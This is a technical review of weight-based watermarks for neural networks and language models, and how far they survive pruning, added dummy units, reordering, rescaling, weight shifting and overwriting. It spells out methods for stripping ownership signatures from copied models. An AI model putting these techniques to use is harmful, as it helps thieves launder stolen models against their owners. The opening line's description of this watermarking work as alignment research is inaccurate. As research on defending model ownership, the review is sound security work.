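Research on alignment began with attacks that change a network's weights without removing any. *And Then There Were None* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that combines three changes that don't affect the network's outputs. It shuffles the units in a layer, multiplies a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divides its outgoing weights by the same number, and reverses the signs of some weights while adjusting neighbouring layers to compensate. The attacker needs no training data and doesn't have to know which scheme the owner used or whether the network has a signature. The attack left the signatures almost random across nine schemes.

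Shuffling the marked layer's filters doesn't change a filter-averaged signature, but shuffling its input channels moves the averages in blocks of nine and scrambles the reading. Moderate rescaling does little harm. If an attacker multiplies each input channel's weights by a random number between 0.6 and 1.4, the bit-error formula predicts almost no wrong bits in the best case. Reversing signs is much more damaging. If the attacker reverses the signs of half the filters and lets the next normalisation step compensate, the copies of the signature in the two halves cancel in the average. Removing that half would leave the other copies intact.

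*Find the Lady* (2023) undoes the shuffling by comparing units by cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two lists of weights and ignores their lengths, and putting the units back in order. The verifier could then retrieve the Uchida signature. Ignoring length makes the matching immune to rescaling, but it also means the similarity can miss rescaling that changes what the network does. In one demonstration, rescaling weights without compensating stopped the network from detecting a pedestrian, yet the similarity was still exactly one.

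### Added units

An attacker can also change the layer's shape by adding units. Yan, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, call these additions dummy neurons and describe three kinds:

- A unit with only zeros as its incoming or outgoing weights contributes nothing, but it is easy to spot.
- A group of units can share the same incoming weights and have outgoing weights that cancel, such as 0.5, −0.2 and −0.3.
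- An existing unit can be split into several. A unit with an outgoing weight of 0.6 might become two units with the same incoming weights and outgoing weights of 0.9 and −0.3.

Eight of the nine schemes Yan and colleagues tested could not produce a reading once the layer had changed size. The greedy scheme, which always selects a fixed number of values, did produce one, but it was wrong. To get readings from the others, they deleted the units with the smallest average weights until the layer had its original size. This did not restore the signatures. In most cases, adding fewer than 5% dummy units was enough to push the error rate past the decision threshold.

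A more careful clean-up merges units with proportional incoming weights and deletes any whose outgoing weights cancel. It removed all the dummy units, but every signature still failed, with error rates between 52% and 62% on a scale where 50% is the decision threshold. For the Uchida scheme, the scaled rate of 53% means that about 46% of bits were read wrongly.

Yan and colleagues attribute the failure to the lost scale of the weights. For a projection signature, the lost order of the units is the more likely cause, because the attack also shuffles them, the clean-up doesn't restore their order, and moderate rescaling should flip few of the signature's bits. Yan and colleagues argue that a verifier with the original network could restore both order and scale, but they give no error rates for that case.

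### Recovery with the owner's copy

*Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* describes a recovery procedure called CANON, which runs a set of inputs through the altered network and records when and how strongly each channel activates. Channels that switch on and off together and have proportional activations are candidates for merging. CANON deletes a group if its outgoing weights cancel in every layer that receives its output, and otherwise merges the group into one channel. It then rewrites all the later layers to fit.

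This clean-up removes the dummy channels but doesn't restore the original order. The verifier then compares every filter in the recovered layer with every filter in the owner's copy and pairs them, closest first. The check passes if every pair differs by less than a set tolerance.

An attack that added 20% dummy channels to ResNet-18 and also reordered and rescaled channels left 45–61% of the Uchida signature's bits correct. After the clean-up alone, 43–60% were correct, and after matching to the owner's copy, all were correct. The other schemes also returned to their original scores on all four networks tested, and the results held when the attacker doubled the number of channels in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. Recovery typically took around ten seconds.

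In another test, the attacker added dummy channels without deliberately reordering or rescaling anything. The clean-up restored every bit of the Uchida signature when the dummies were silent or cancelled one another. It restored only 58% of the bits when channels had been split, probably because merging the pieces can change the channel order. Recovering the signature therefore requires both removing the surplus channels and having the remaining ones in the right places.

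Every attack in these experiments added channels and none removed a working one. The whole original layer was therefore still present, and the recovered filters matched the owner's copy with no measurable difference. CANON's 100% recovery does not show how many bits survive channel pruning.

The matching step would also need changes to handle a pruned network. It pairs every filter with a counterpart by comparing their full lists of weights, but a pruned layer has fewer filters, and each remaining filter may have fewer weights. The step would have to accept partial matches, compare only the surviving channels and allow for retraining. Inserting zeros in the right places would then restore the size the key requires, but it would not recover the weights in the missing channels.

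A close match to the owner's copy is strong evidence that one network derives from the other, even before anyone extracts the signature. The match doesn't show which network came first, since a thief can also present a copy. The signature can show that if the owner registered the key beforehand. *RIGA* suggests registering it with a cryptographic commitment and a timestamp.

### What experiments have measured

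Few published studies measure how the bit error rate changes with the share of channels or filters removed. The closest direct evidence comes from *RIGA*, which tests its trained extractor against fine-pruning, an attack that removes neurons until accuracy drops noticeably and then retrains the network. The tests cover a gentle retraining schedule and an aggressive one, whose starting learning rates of 0.01 to 0.05 are 100 to 500 times the rate used in the original training.

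The paper reports the network's accuracy when the signature first showed moderate damage, defined as a bit error rate (BER) above 15% or an embedding loss above 0.1. A dash in the table means the damage never reached that level.

| Task | Random guessing | Rate 0.01 | Rate 0.02 | Rate 0.03 | Rate 0.04 | Rate 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising digits | 10% | – | – | 8.9% | 10.8% | 10.2% |
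| Classifying faces by gender | 50% | – | 51.0% | 50.0% | 51.6% | 50.0% |
| Rating food reviews | 20% | – | – | – | 22.4% | 22.9% |

Pruning damaged the signature only in networks that did little better than guessing, and never under the gentle schedule. Even then, a bit error rate of 15% means about 38 wrong bits out of 256, which would still pass a threshold set for a one-in-a-million chance of a false match.

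The results reflect retraining more than pruning. *RIGA* reports the same test without pruning, and the signature crossed the damage threshold at the same learning rates on all three tasks. The high learning rate evidently caused the damage, and pruning made no visible difference. But the paper doesn't report what share of neurons was removed or from which layers, so the marked layer may have lost few or none. It also doesn't report the signature's condition after pruning but before retraining. The extractor takes a fixed number of inputs, so the marked layer must have kept its shape, either because the pruned neurons stayed in place as zeros or because the pruning happened elsewhere. Either way, the test doesn't cover physically removing neurons from the marked layer.

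*HufuNet* (2021) claims robustness to cutting out or adding kernels, the blocks of weights in a convolutional layer. The owner splits a small network in two, hides one half inside the protected network and keeps the other half secret. Verification uses the two halves together, so the result can't be converted into a bit error rate for a signature read with a projection key.

The best available evidence for a projection signature combines the estimate for lost channels with recovery results from networks that had lost none. A direct test would remove a growing share of the marked layer's input channels, align the remaining ones with the owner's copy, and count the wrong bits before and after retraining. Repeating the test with the same number of filters removed would show whether averaging protects the signature as well as the calculation suggests.

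### Using pruning to write the signature

Zhao and colleagues use channel pruning to write a signature. They store it in the number of channels removed from each layer, so it doesn't depend on the values of the remaining weights.

To encode a signature in pruning rates, the owner divides it into short segments, one for each chosen layer, and divides the range of rates from 0 to 70% into equal intervals, one for each possible segment value. With two bits per layer, there are four intervals, each 17.5 percentage points wide. The segment 10 is the number two in binary, and its interval runs from 35% to 52.5%. The owner prunes at the midpoint, 43.75%, which removes 28 channels from a layer of 64. To read the segment, the verifier calculates the pruning rate from the 36 remaining channels and the original 64, then finds the interval that contains it.

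The payload depends on the number of layers in the network. At one to three bits per layer, VGG-19 holds 16 to 48 bits and ResNet-164 holds 162 to 486. A 16-bit signature is too short to reduce the probability of a chance match to one in a million, even when the verifier reads every bit correctly.

Zeroing individual weights or retraining can't change the number of channels, so this signature survives both. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that packing more bits into a layer makes the signature less robust to structural changes, but they don't test it against further channel pruning. In the example above, removing six more channels raises the rate to 53% and changes the segment from 10 to 11. Adding six dummy channels instead lowers the rate to 34% and changes the segment to 01, with no loss of accuracy. With three bits per layer, adding or removing three channels would be enough to change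 the segment.

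## Signatures in language model weights

Modern language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). An embedding matrix turns each token into a list of numbers, which a stack of layers then updates. In LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with seven billion weights, each list has 4,096 numbers and the stack has 32 layers. Each layer has an attention part, in which several heads work in parallel to bring in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part with thousands of hidden units.

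The Uchida signature survives pruning partly because 64 convolutional filters each carry a copy of it. Transformer layers have no such filters. Their matrices have one weight for each pair of an input and an output, and the schemes below don't average over inputs or outputs but rely on the large number of weights. One attention matrix in LLaMA-7B has 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or nearly 17 million, about 455 times as many as the layer that Uchida and colleagues pruned. Training a signature into a model this large takes a lot of computation, so these schemes edit a finished model.

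### Pruning with sample text

Engineers can prune a language model by weight size alone, but many use methods that also account for its inputs. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that use sample text to keep the pruned model's behaviour close to the original's. The best known are Wanda and SparseGPT, both from 2023.

Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by the norm of its input over the sample text. Among the weights that feed the same output, it zeroes those with the lowest scores. A weight of 0.5 on an input with norm 1 scores 0.5, while a weight of 0.2 on an input with norm 10 scores 2, so Wanda removes the larger weight first.

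Wanda leaves the surviving weights unchanged, so the bit-error formula for projection signatures still applies. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights first and therefore the least squared norm possible at any sparsity, so Wanda must remove at least as much. A projection signature should therefore lose slightly more bits under Wanda than under magnitude pruning, even though Wanda usually harms the model less.

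SparseGPT also adjusts the surviving weights to make up for the ones it removes. Suppose an output is 0.5a + 0.2b + 0.6c, and the inputs a and b are always equal in the sample text. SparseGPT can zero the weight on b and raise the weight on a to 0.7 without changing the output on that text. But this can change a signature bit read from the same weights. With the key row − + +, the sum before pruning is −0.5 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.3, so the bit is 1. Zeroing the weight on b alone would leave a sum of 0.1 and the same bit, but also raising the weight on a brings the sum to −0.1 and flips the bit.

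Many of a layer's inputs are correlated, so its weights can change in many ways that barely affect its output. A random key is chosen without regard to these correlations, so such changes can raise or lower the sums computed with it. Pruning can therefore preserve the layer's output and still change the signature's bits.

### Reordered and rescaled copies

Fernandez and colleagues write a signature by choosing among equivalent versions of the same model. The owner can swap two attention heads, or two feed-forward units along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, without changing the output. The owner can also multiply the scales of a normalisation step by some factors and divide the weights that follow by the same factors. Rotating a head's query and key matrices together also preserves the output, because the head uses the outputs of these matrices only in products with each other.

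The owner stores one byte at each place in the model by picking one of 256 agreed transformations. Reordering the heads and feed-forward units in every layer of LLaMA-7B stores 64 bytes, or 512 bits. Rescaling stores the same amount and rotation stores half as much, so a signature that uses all three has 1,280 bits. To read a byte, the verifier applies each of the 256 transformations to the owner's original matrix and picks the one whose result is closest to the suspect matrix.

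Fernandez and colleagues zeroed the smallest 50% of the weights in LLaMA-7B and still read every byte of the signature correctly, whether they used one of the three methods or all three together. They averaged these results over 100 marked copies.

A simple estimate, which is not in the paper, shows the margin for reading the signature correctly after pruning. The distance between two matrices is defined here as the sum of their squared differences divided by the original's squared norm. A pruned matrix differs from the correctly reordered original only in the weights that pruning removed, so the distance is f, the share of the squared norm removed. A wrong reordering pairs unrelated weights, which gives a distance of about 2 − f. The table assumes normally distributed weights.

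| Share of the matrix zeroed, smallest first | Distance to the right version | Distance to a wrong version |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.07 | 1.93 |
| 80% | 0.35 | 1.65 |
| 95% | 0.72 | 1.28 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 1.08 |

In such large matrices, chance variation in these distances is tiny compared with the gap, even at 99% pruning. A reordering signature should therefore remain detectable even after pruning has made the model useless.

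Magnitude pruning may do more damage to a rescaled copy than to the original, because rescaling changes which weights are smallest. Fernandez and colleagues use factors from 0.1 to 10. If the owner divides a weight by 10, it may fall below the pruning cut-off, although its input is now ten times larger and the weight matters as much as before. Wanda avoids this problem because its score multiplies the weight by the input, so the factor cancels. Fernandez and colleagues report no task scores after pruning, so they didn't measure whether rescaling increases the damage.

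*Robust and Efficient Watermarking of Large Language Models Using Error Correction Codes* (Luan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses only reordering. It encodes a 24-bit identifier as a sequence of orderings, one for each of 33 to 73 places in the model, with enough redundancy to correct wrong ones. The verifier recovers each ordering by pairing the columns of the suspect matrix with those of the original to minimize the total distance between them.

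The verifier recovered every ordering correctly from six language models pruned with Wanda and with SparseGPT, at 50% and 70% sparsity, making no errors in 1,400 readings. SparseGPT's adjustments to the remaining weights weren't large enough to make the verifier mistake one column for another.

Luan and colleagues also prove that the pairing is correct if every column of the original differs from every other by more than twice the largest change to any column. For unrelated columns of similar length, this holds as long as pruning removes less than half of the squared norm. If the weights are normally distributed and the smallest are pruned first, this allows a sparsity of up to about 88%.

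Anyone who knows the method can reorder the model again without reducing its performance. Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that this erases the record of which user leaked the copy, although the owner can still show that the model is a copy.

### A signature in the token embeddings

*Invariant-Based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) stores a signature in the embedding matrix rows of 50 randomly chosen tokens. The owner first calculates a reference matrix from the rows of some other tokens and the first layer's query and key matrices. This reference matrix is based on the product of queries and keys, which stays the same if an attacker rotates or rescales the two matrices without changing the model's outputs.

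For each chosen token, the owner shuffles the entries in that token's row into a secret order and solves for a few of them (5 to 20 in the experiments) so that the reference matrix multiplied by the shuffled row gives zero. The owner scales the solved values down before storing them so they don't stand out, and the verifier scales them back up.

The verifier repeats the multiplication on the suspect model. Since pruning moves the results away from zero, the verifier compares each one with results from random shuffles of the same row. In one setting, a token passes if its result is among the smallest 20%, and the claim succeeds if at least 30 of the 50 tokens pass. If each token of an innocent model passes independently with a probability of 0.2, a false claim would succeed less than once in a billion tries. Pruning also shrinks the results from the shuffles, so a row doesn't pass just because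 most of its weights are gone.

This procedure tests whether a signature is present and doesn't return a string, so it has no bit error rate. Guo and colleagues report detection rates for Llama3-8B, Phi3-4B and Gemma-2B at pruning ratios from 0.1 to 0.9, in steps of 0.2. At 0.1, detection was close to 100% for all three. Detection dropped beyond 0.3, but Guo and colleagues consider this irrelevant because accuracy on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, also fell sharply.

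That reasoning applies only to the pruning Guo and colleagues used. They describe it as zeroing a share of neurons across the whole model, but don't say how they ranked the neurons. SparseGPT can zero half the weights of a large model with much less damage, so a thief would still want the pruned model. However, engineers who use SparseGPT or Wanda usually leave the embedding matrix alone, so the 50 marked rows would stay intact and pruning would disturb only the reference matrix. Guo and colleagues didn't test either method.

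C-Eval is also a poor measure of damage to the smallest model. Before pruning, Gemma-2B scored 32% on its four-option questions, only about seven points above chance.

### Projections across many matrices

*LineageMark* (Zhang, Xu and Zhu, 2026) describes a scheme much closer to Uchida's. It is meant for models that pass from one contributor to the next, each of whom adds a signature. As in Yao and colleagues' NeuralMark, secret information determines which weights carry the signature. Here, the key assigns weights from many matrices to each bit and gives each weight a sign. The verifier adds up the signed weights in each matrix and takes a vote among the matrices, weighted by the size of each sum, which is equivalent to taking the sign of the total across all matrices. The verifier doesn't need the original model.

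To write a bit, the contributor checks whether the sum in each matrix has the right sign and a margin of at least 0.5. If it doesn't, they spread the missing amount evenly over the weights that the scheme allows to change.

Zhang and colleagues select these weights with a procedure meant to find stable ones, which takes about 12 minutes on OPT-1.3B, a model with 1.3 billion weights. As they describe it, the procedure calculates a stability score for each row, multiplies it by the size of each weight, and keeps the top 75% of weights within the row. But all the weights in a row share the same stability score, so it can't affect their ranking, and the procedure just keeps the largest 75%. This should still help against smallest-first pruning, which would hardly touch the edited weights until it had zeroed about a quarter of each row.

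Zhang and colleagues, however, randomly pruned a copy of OPT-1.3B that carried four 32-bit signatures. All 128 bits were correct with 20% and 40% of the weights zeroed, but six were wrong at 60%. Five of the six errors were in the oldest signature, which may have lost some of its margin during three earlier rounds of fine-tuning. The bit-error formula for random pruning fits these results well. When fitted to the six errors at 60%, it predicts fewer than one error at 40% and about 20 at 80%.

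The oldest signature still had 27 matching bits at 60% pruning, and Zhang and colleagues accept a claim with at least 24. But random bits would produce 24 or more matches about once in 290 tries, and one of the 200 trials they ran with wrong keys (50 keys on each of four signatures) passed. The chance of 27 or more matches is about one in 18,000. Keeping the chance of a false match below one in a million would require 30 matches, so the oldest signature would fail. A longer payload could avoid this problem. Zhang and colleagues embedded 512 bits without errors, but they report no pruning test at that length.

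Only Guo and colleagues report task scores alongside their pruning results, so the other tests don't show whether the pruned models were still worth stealing.

| Source | Model | Pruning | Share zeroed | Signature reading | Task performance after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandez and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | smallest-first | 50% | all bits correct | not reported |
| Luan and colleagues | six models, 1–8 billion weights | Wanda and SparseGPT | 50% and 70% | all orderings correct | not in the main text |
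| Guo and colleagues | three models, 2–8 billion weights | neurons, across the model | 10% | detection near 100% | falls sharply beyond 30% |
| Zhang and colleagues | OPT-1.3B | random | 20% and 40% | 128 of 128 bits correct | not reported |
| Zhang and colleagues | OPT-1.3B | random | 60% | 122 of 128 bits correct | not reported |

The gap matters most for random pruning. Zeroing 60% of normally distributed weights at random removes as much squared norm as zeroing the 91% with the smallest magnitudes, so OPT-1.3B was probably useless by the time the first signature bits flipped.

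There is less evidence for other schemes. *EmMark* (2024) stores 300 signature bits per layer in models with 8-bit weights and 40 per layer in models with 4-bit weights. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes EmMark's signature as robust to pruning, while Guo and colleagues list it as not resistant. *SEAL*, which reads its signature from a language model's internal activations, considers five common types of attack, which do not include pruning.

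### Removing heads, dimensions and layers

Structured pruning of language models removes entire rows, columns or layers, and Gloaguen and colleagues note that the model usually needs fine-tuning afterwards. Fernandez, Luan, Zhang and their colleagues report no tests of structured pruning, and Guo and colleagues only zeroed neurons, so what follows is inferred from how each scheme reads its signature.

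Removing whole layers should do little harm to a reordering signature. If an engineer drops 8 of the 32 layers in LLaMA-7B, 48 of the signature's 64 bytes remain. Fernandez and colleagues put the chance of even eight matching bytes at about one in 100 million. The scheme of Luan and colleagues uses 65 orderings in Llama2-7B, and its code can recover the identifier from a single correct ordering if the verifier knows that the others are missing. In both schemes, the verifier first has to work out which layers survived and can use the owner's copy to do so.

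The signature of Guo and colleagues depends only on the embedding matrix and the first layer, so removing later layers doesn't affect it. If the first layer is removed, the verifier can't calculate the reference matrix from the suspect model, but could presumably use the one from the owner's copy.

LineageMark is more vulnerable to layer removal because its key depends on layer numbers. If an engineer drops the tenth layer, the number of every later layer falls by one, and the verifier reads those layers with the wrong parts of the key. Correcting the numbering would probably require the original model, which the scheme doesn't otherwise need. A signature in a single matrix is at even greater risk. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) describes an experiment that put a 128-bit signature in one feed-forward matrix. The signature survived fine-tuning, with a raw bit error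 rate below 3%, but dropping the layer that contains the matrix would delete it.

Removing heads or feed-forward units leaves gaps in a signature stored in their order. Suppose the owner arranged four heads in the order 3, 1, 4, 2, and an engineer removes head 4, so the verifier finds 3, 1, 2. In the scheme of Fernandez and colleagues, the verifier only has to decide which of 256 agreed orders fits best, and the surviving heads are normally enough to do that. Luan and colleagues convert the complete order into a number, but the missing head could have stood in any of four places. Trying every possibility is impractical when thousands of feed-forward units are missing. The verifier could instead compare the surviving order with the orders for identifiers already issued.

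LLaMA-7B represents each token with 4,096 numbers, called hidden dimensions. The whole model uses these dimensions, so removing some of them shrinks nearly every matrix. The columns that Luan and colleagues compare would become shorter but should still be easy to tell apart. The embedding signature is more vulnerable, because each marked row would lose entries, possibly including some that the owner had solved for. If an engineer removes a quarter of the dimensions at random, a row with ten solved entries has a 94% chance of losing at least one. Its result would then no longer be zero, but it might still be small enough to pass the ranking test.

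An engineer can also drop tokens that an application doesn't need. Because this could delete marked rows, Guo and colleagues choose the rows at random instead of picking rare tokens. Dropping a random half of the vocabulary would leave about 25 of the 50 rows, too few for a rule that requires 30 passes. The verifier could fix this by counting only the marked tokens that remain, since 25 passes out of 25 would be overwhelming evidence.

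The fine-tuning that follows structured pruning can do further damage, but the measurements of its effect come only from unpruned models. Luan and colleagues found at most one wrong ordering in any model after fine-tuning on up to 100 million tokens of text. In the single-user version of Guo and colleagues' scheme, between 76% and 100% of the marked tokens still passed the 20% ranking test after fine-tuning on 100,000 examples. Even at 76%, 38 tokens pass, eight more than an ownership claim requires.

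## Pruning aimed at the layer or weights that hold the signature

Most schemes put the signature in a single layer, and some use only part of that layer. An attacker who knew or guessed where it was could prune there and leave the rest of the network intact. Few published tests measure the effect of such an attack, which depends on how much the attacker knows.

### What the attacker may know

According to *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (2020), the success of a removal attack usually depends on whether the attacker knows that a signature is present, knows the scheme used to write it, and has data for retraining. For pruning, it also matters whether the attacker knows where the signature is. Nagai and colleagues advise owners to keep both the key and the choice of layer secret.

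| The attacker knows | Pruning choice this opens up | Published pruning tests |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | any order, across the whole network | Chen and colleagues, *RIGA* and MPAI (smallest-first); Lukas and colleagues (random) |
| the scheme | an order or type of layer that the scheme relies on | none designed around a scheme |
| the marked layer | that layer alone | Uchida and colleagues (three orders); Li, Tondi and Barni (random); Yao and colleagues (random) |
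| the exact weights | those weights alone | none |
| the key | weights chosen for their effect on the bits | none |

The tests in the third row pruned only the marked layer, and none of them retrained the network afterwards. MPAI's test standard also includes single-layer pruning. In *RIGA*'s overwriting test, the attacker has everything except the extractor's weights and so knows which layer is marked, but the paper's pruning test does not use that knowledge.

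The bit-error formula for projection signatures assumes that the damage is unrelated to the key, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who has the key. Yan and colleagues note that usually only the owner knows the details of a signature until verification begins. After a dispute, however, other people may have seen the key while unpruned copies of the network are still in circulation.

### Whether accuracy always fails first

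The usual defence of weight signatures is that pruning ruins the network before it erases the signature. Yan and colleagues write that removing a signature completely requires pruning so many weights that the loss of performance is unacceptable. One of the two works they cite for this, the Uchida experiment, does not report the pruned network's accuracy.

*RIGA* and *DeepSigns* provide better support, since their signatures showed substantial errors only in networks that had lost much of their accuracy. But both pruned the whole network, so the drop in accuracy reflected damage to every layer. A weight signature depends only on its own layer, so an attacker can prune that layer alone without damaging the others.

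In tests by Li, Tondi and Barni, zeroing 10% of one layer's weights at random lowered accuracy by about two percentage points in early layers and hardly at all in late ones.

A projection signature confined to one layer can't survive if pruning sets every weight in that layer to zero, because every projection sum is then zero too and the reading contains no information. The signature is protected from such pruning because the network needs the layer to function.

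The bit-error formula gives a rough idea of how close to complete loss an attacker would have to come. With a 256-bit signature, a claim under the one-in-a-million rule fails at 90 wrong bits. The estimates below are for the layer that Uchida and colleagues pruned, and each range runs from the estimate for identical filters to the estimate for independent ones.

| Order of pruning | Sparsity of the marked layer at 90 wrong bits | Weights left out of 36,864 |
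|---|---|---|
| random | 89–96% | about 1,600–3,900 |
| smallest-first | 98.6–99.6% | about 160–500 |

These figures are extrapolated well beyond 80% sparsity, the highest level for which Uchida and colleagues give an error count. Under Yao and colleagues' stricter threshold, which allows 30 wrong bits, smallest-first pruning would defeat the ownership claim at 86–94%. Either way, the attacker has to remove most of the layer's weights, and nearly all of them under the more lenient threshold. Whether the model remains usable then depends on whether the rest of the network can learn to compensate.

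The experiment by Yao and colleagues, who pruned only the marked layer of a ResNet-18, comes closest to an answer. Accuracy had collapsed by the time sparsity reached 80%, which shows that the network relied on that layer, but some of the loss may be easy to repair. Random pruning shrinks the layer's outputs, but the normalisation step that follows still uses statistics recorded before the pruning. Retraining would update those statistics.

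When Yao and colleagues moved a NeuralMark network from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, it reached 50% accuracy if they retrained only the marked layer and the final classifier, compared with 72% if they retrained every layer. They conclude that it is hard to keep the network useful when attacking only the marked layer. But in this experiment, the layers outside the marked layer and classifier stayed fixed. After aimed pruning, an attacker could retrain those layers to make up for the loss of the marked one, which may be much easier.

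Fine-pruning includes retraining, but neither *RIGA* nor Lukas and colleagues report a version confined to the marked layer. None of these studies plots accuracy after retraining against the sparsity of the marked layer alone. Such a test would need to record the bit error rate before and after retraining for layers at several depths. It would also need an unmarked layer of the same size for comparison, because embedding a signature may change how much the network relies on a layer.

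The results would probably depend on the architecture. In a residual network, shortcuts bypass most layers, so the network may still work after losing one. In a plain network such as VGG16, data must pass through each layer in turn, so deleting an entire layer would disconnect the input from the output.

### Removing the largest weights first

*RIGA* reports a harsher test than ordinary compression, in which pruning removed the largest weights first. On the digit and face tasks, the BER was still negligible with more than 95% of the weights gone, although accuracy fell sooner than under smallest-first pruning. The paper concludes that no particular subset of the weights holds too much of the signature. (The captions of the two pruning plots give the orders the opposite way round from the text. The text is probably right, since it describes a faster loss of accuracy under largest-first pruning,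 as one would expect.)

The test selected weights by size, not location, and the paper doesn't report how many weights remained in the marked layer. If one cut-off applied to the whole network, a layer with unusually small weights could have kept most of them while other layers lost nearly all of theirs.

If the marked layer did lose the largest 95% of its weights, an evenly spread signature would not explain the result. A normally distributed layer would keep less than 0.01% of its squared norm. For a projection signature with the margin fitted to the Uchida experiment, the formula then predicts about 126 wrong bits out of 256, which is no better than chance. Either the marked layer kept far more than 5% of its weights, or the trained extractor can return the signature from a nearly empty layer. If the extractor can do that, the result is not evidence of robustness. Running the extractor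 on an all-zero layer would help rule out this possibility.

### Detecting a marked layer

Keeping a signature's location secret offers little protection if an attacker can infer it from the weights. Wang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Attacks on Digital Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, showed that the Uchida scheme changes the statistical distribution of the weights in a way that reveals the presence and length of a signature. They used this information to remove the signature by overwriting it, not by pruning.

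This seems to contradict Uchida and colleagues, who found that a random key left the distribution of the marked layer's weights almost unchanged. A rough calculation, which is in neither paper, suggests that both findings can be true. The embedding penalty moves all 64 weights at a position together, so its effect should be much clearer in the averages over filters than in the individual weights. Judging from the unmarked network's embedding loss, its averages had a typical size of about 0.08, but they would need a typical size of at least 0.29 to carry the 256 bits.

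If the filters are otherwise independent, the averages more than triple while the spread of the individual weights grows by only about 8%. A reader could easily miss the wider spread in a histogram. The distribution might also reveal the signature's length, because 512 bits would need averages of about 0.9 at the same margin.

Yao and colleagues also rely on histograms to argue that NeuralMark would be hard for an attacker to detect. *RIGA* shows the weakness of this kind of evidence. Of the three schemes it compares, DeepSigns changed the weight distribution least, yet a trained detector still recognised networks marked with it more than 90% of the time.

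The detectors in *RIGA* are neural networks, each trained on 1,024 marked and 1,024 unmarked networks. On the digit task, *RIGA* reports that detection accuracy rose above 95% when the owner made no attempt to hide the signature, but rarely exceeded 60% when the owner also trained the marked network to fool a detector. Guessing would give 50%. Results on the other two tasks were similar. The hiding technique also works with the Uchida scheme and DeepSigns, so an owner can use it without *RIGA*'s trained extractor.

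These detectors only had to decide whether a given layer held a signature, not which of the network's layers held it. Suppose an attacker had an equally good detector for every layer of a 50-layer network. If the detectors wrongly flagged 5% of unmarked layers, they would flag two or three in addition to the marked one, which leaves a short list. With an error rate of 40%, they would flag about 20 unmarked layers and miss the marked one 40% of the time, so hiding the signature would make such a search almost useless.

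The detectors are also expensive. At the $43 that Lukas and colleagues paid to train one ImageNet classifier, 2,048 classifiers would cost about $88,000. Anyone who can train that many networks on the owner's data has little reason to steal one, and *RIGA* itself calls its assumptions about the attacker overly strong. The more realistic danger is a signature that can be spotted without a trained detector. *RIGA* describes Wang and Kerschbaum's result as a change that visual inspection can detect.

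### An attack designed for one scheme

Lukas and colleagues ran the main test of attackers who know a scheme and adapt to it. For attacks that modify the weights, they gave the attacker a third of the training data.

No tested setting of the general-purpose attacks on the weights removed the Uchida signature within the five-point accuracy limit. These attacks included random pruning, fine-pruning, retraining with strong regularisation, and rounding the weights to a few values. It is unclear from the published summary whether the signature survived these attacks or whether they ruined the network first.

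The only weight-modifying attack that removed the signature was one that Lukas and colleagues designed against this type of scheme. They call it weight shifting. It exploits the fact that the verifier reads averages over filters, so reversing the sign of every filter would make every bit wrong. A complete reversal would also ruin the network, so the attack moves the filters only part of the way and then retrains. It succeeded on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. (Training a new network on the stolen one's outputs also removed the signature, because the new network doesn't inherit the old weights.)

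Weight shifting treats every convolutional layer alike, so keeping the signature's location secret would not have protected it. Reordering the hidden units, another attack designed for a particular scheme, removed the DeepSigns signature without affecting accuracy, although a verifier could undo the reordering by aligning the units before checking for the signature.

These results prove that a signature can pass many general tests and still fail against an attacker who knows how the verifier reads it. Surviving random pruning therefore doesn't show that a signature would survive an informed attack. The results also disprove a broader form of the usual defence, that nobody can remove a weight signature without breaking the network.

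Overwriting provides more evidence against that broader claim. Yao and colleagues embedded a rival signature in a ResNet-18, in the layer known to hold the original one, while retraining the model on a new task. At the highest embedding strength, only 54% of the Uchida signature's bits still matched, which is close to chance, while accuracy stayed roughly the same. All of NeuralMark's bits still matched in the same test.

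Neither result shows that aimed pruning would work. Pruning without the key only shrinks the sums and adds noise. At worst it reduces the accuracy of the signature bits to chance, and only by removing most of the layer's weights. Weight shifting can push a sum past zero without removing any weights, and overwriting can replace the old values with new ones that also suit the task, so both leave the network with more usable weights than pruning does.

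The pruning test by Lukas and colleagues is weak evidence about pruning aimed at the marked layer. That layer had 432 weights in the CIFAR-10 network and 9,408 in the ImageNet network, which matches the first convolutional layer of each design. The CIFAR-10 network has about 36.5 million weights, so random pruning at 95% sparsity zeroed about 410 signature weights along with nearly 35 million others. Any collapse in accuracy therefore can't have been caused mainly by the loss of those 410 weights.

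Zeroing only the first layer might still reduce accuracy substantially, because nothing bypasses it. That could make the first layer a good place for a signature, but its small size limits the payload. The CIFAR-10 layer has 16 filters of 27 weights each, so averaging across the filters leaves 27 values. By the classical result on linear classifiers, 27 values can satisfy about 54 random sign conditions. Lukas and colleagues used 100-bit keys to set their threshold but don't state the length of the embedded Uchida signature. If it was also 100 bits, the CIFAR-10 layer couldn't have held it without errors, which would have made it easier to remove by weight shifting. The ImageNet layer has 147 averaged values, enough for 100 bits, and the attack succeeded there too.

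### Whether there is a small set of weights to target

Attackers often aim pruning at marks that owners read from a model's answers to trigger inputs. *An Information Asymmetry Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking* (2025) explains that they do this because such marks typically depend on a few neurons, while accuracy on ordinary inputs depends on many. Defenders of weight signatures can argue that attackers have no small set of weights to remove when the key is secret and the signature is spread over many weights.

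Within a layer, this reply holds up well for the Uchida scheme. An attacker without the key can't identify a more influential small set of weights than the largest ones. If the attacker zeroes the largest 5% of weights in the marked layer, the formula predicts between one and ten wrong bits out of 256, too few to defeat a claim even under Yao and colleagues' stricter threshold.

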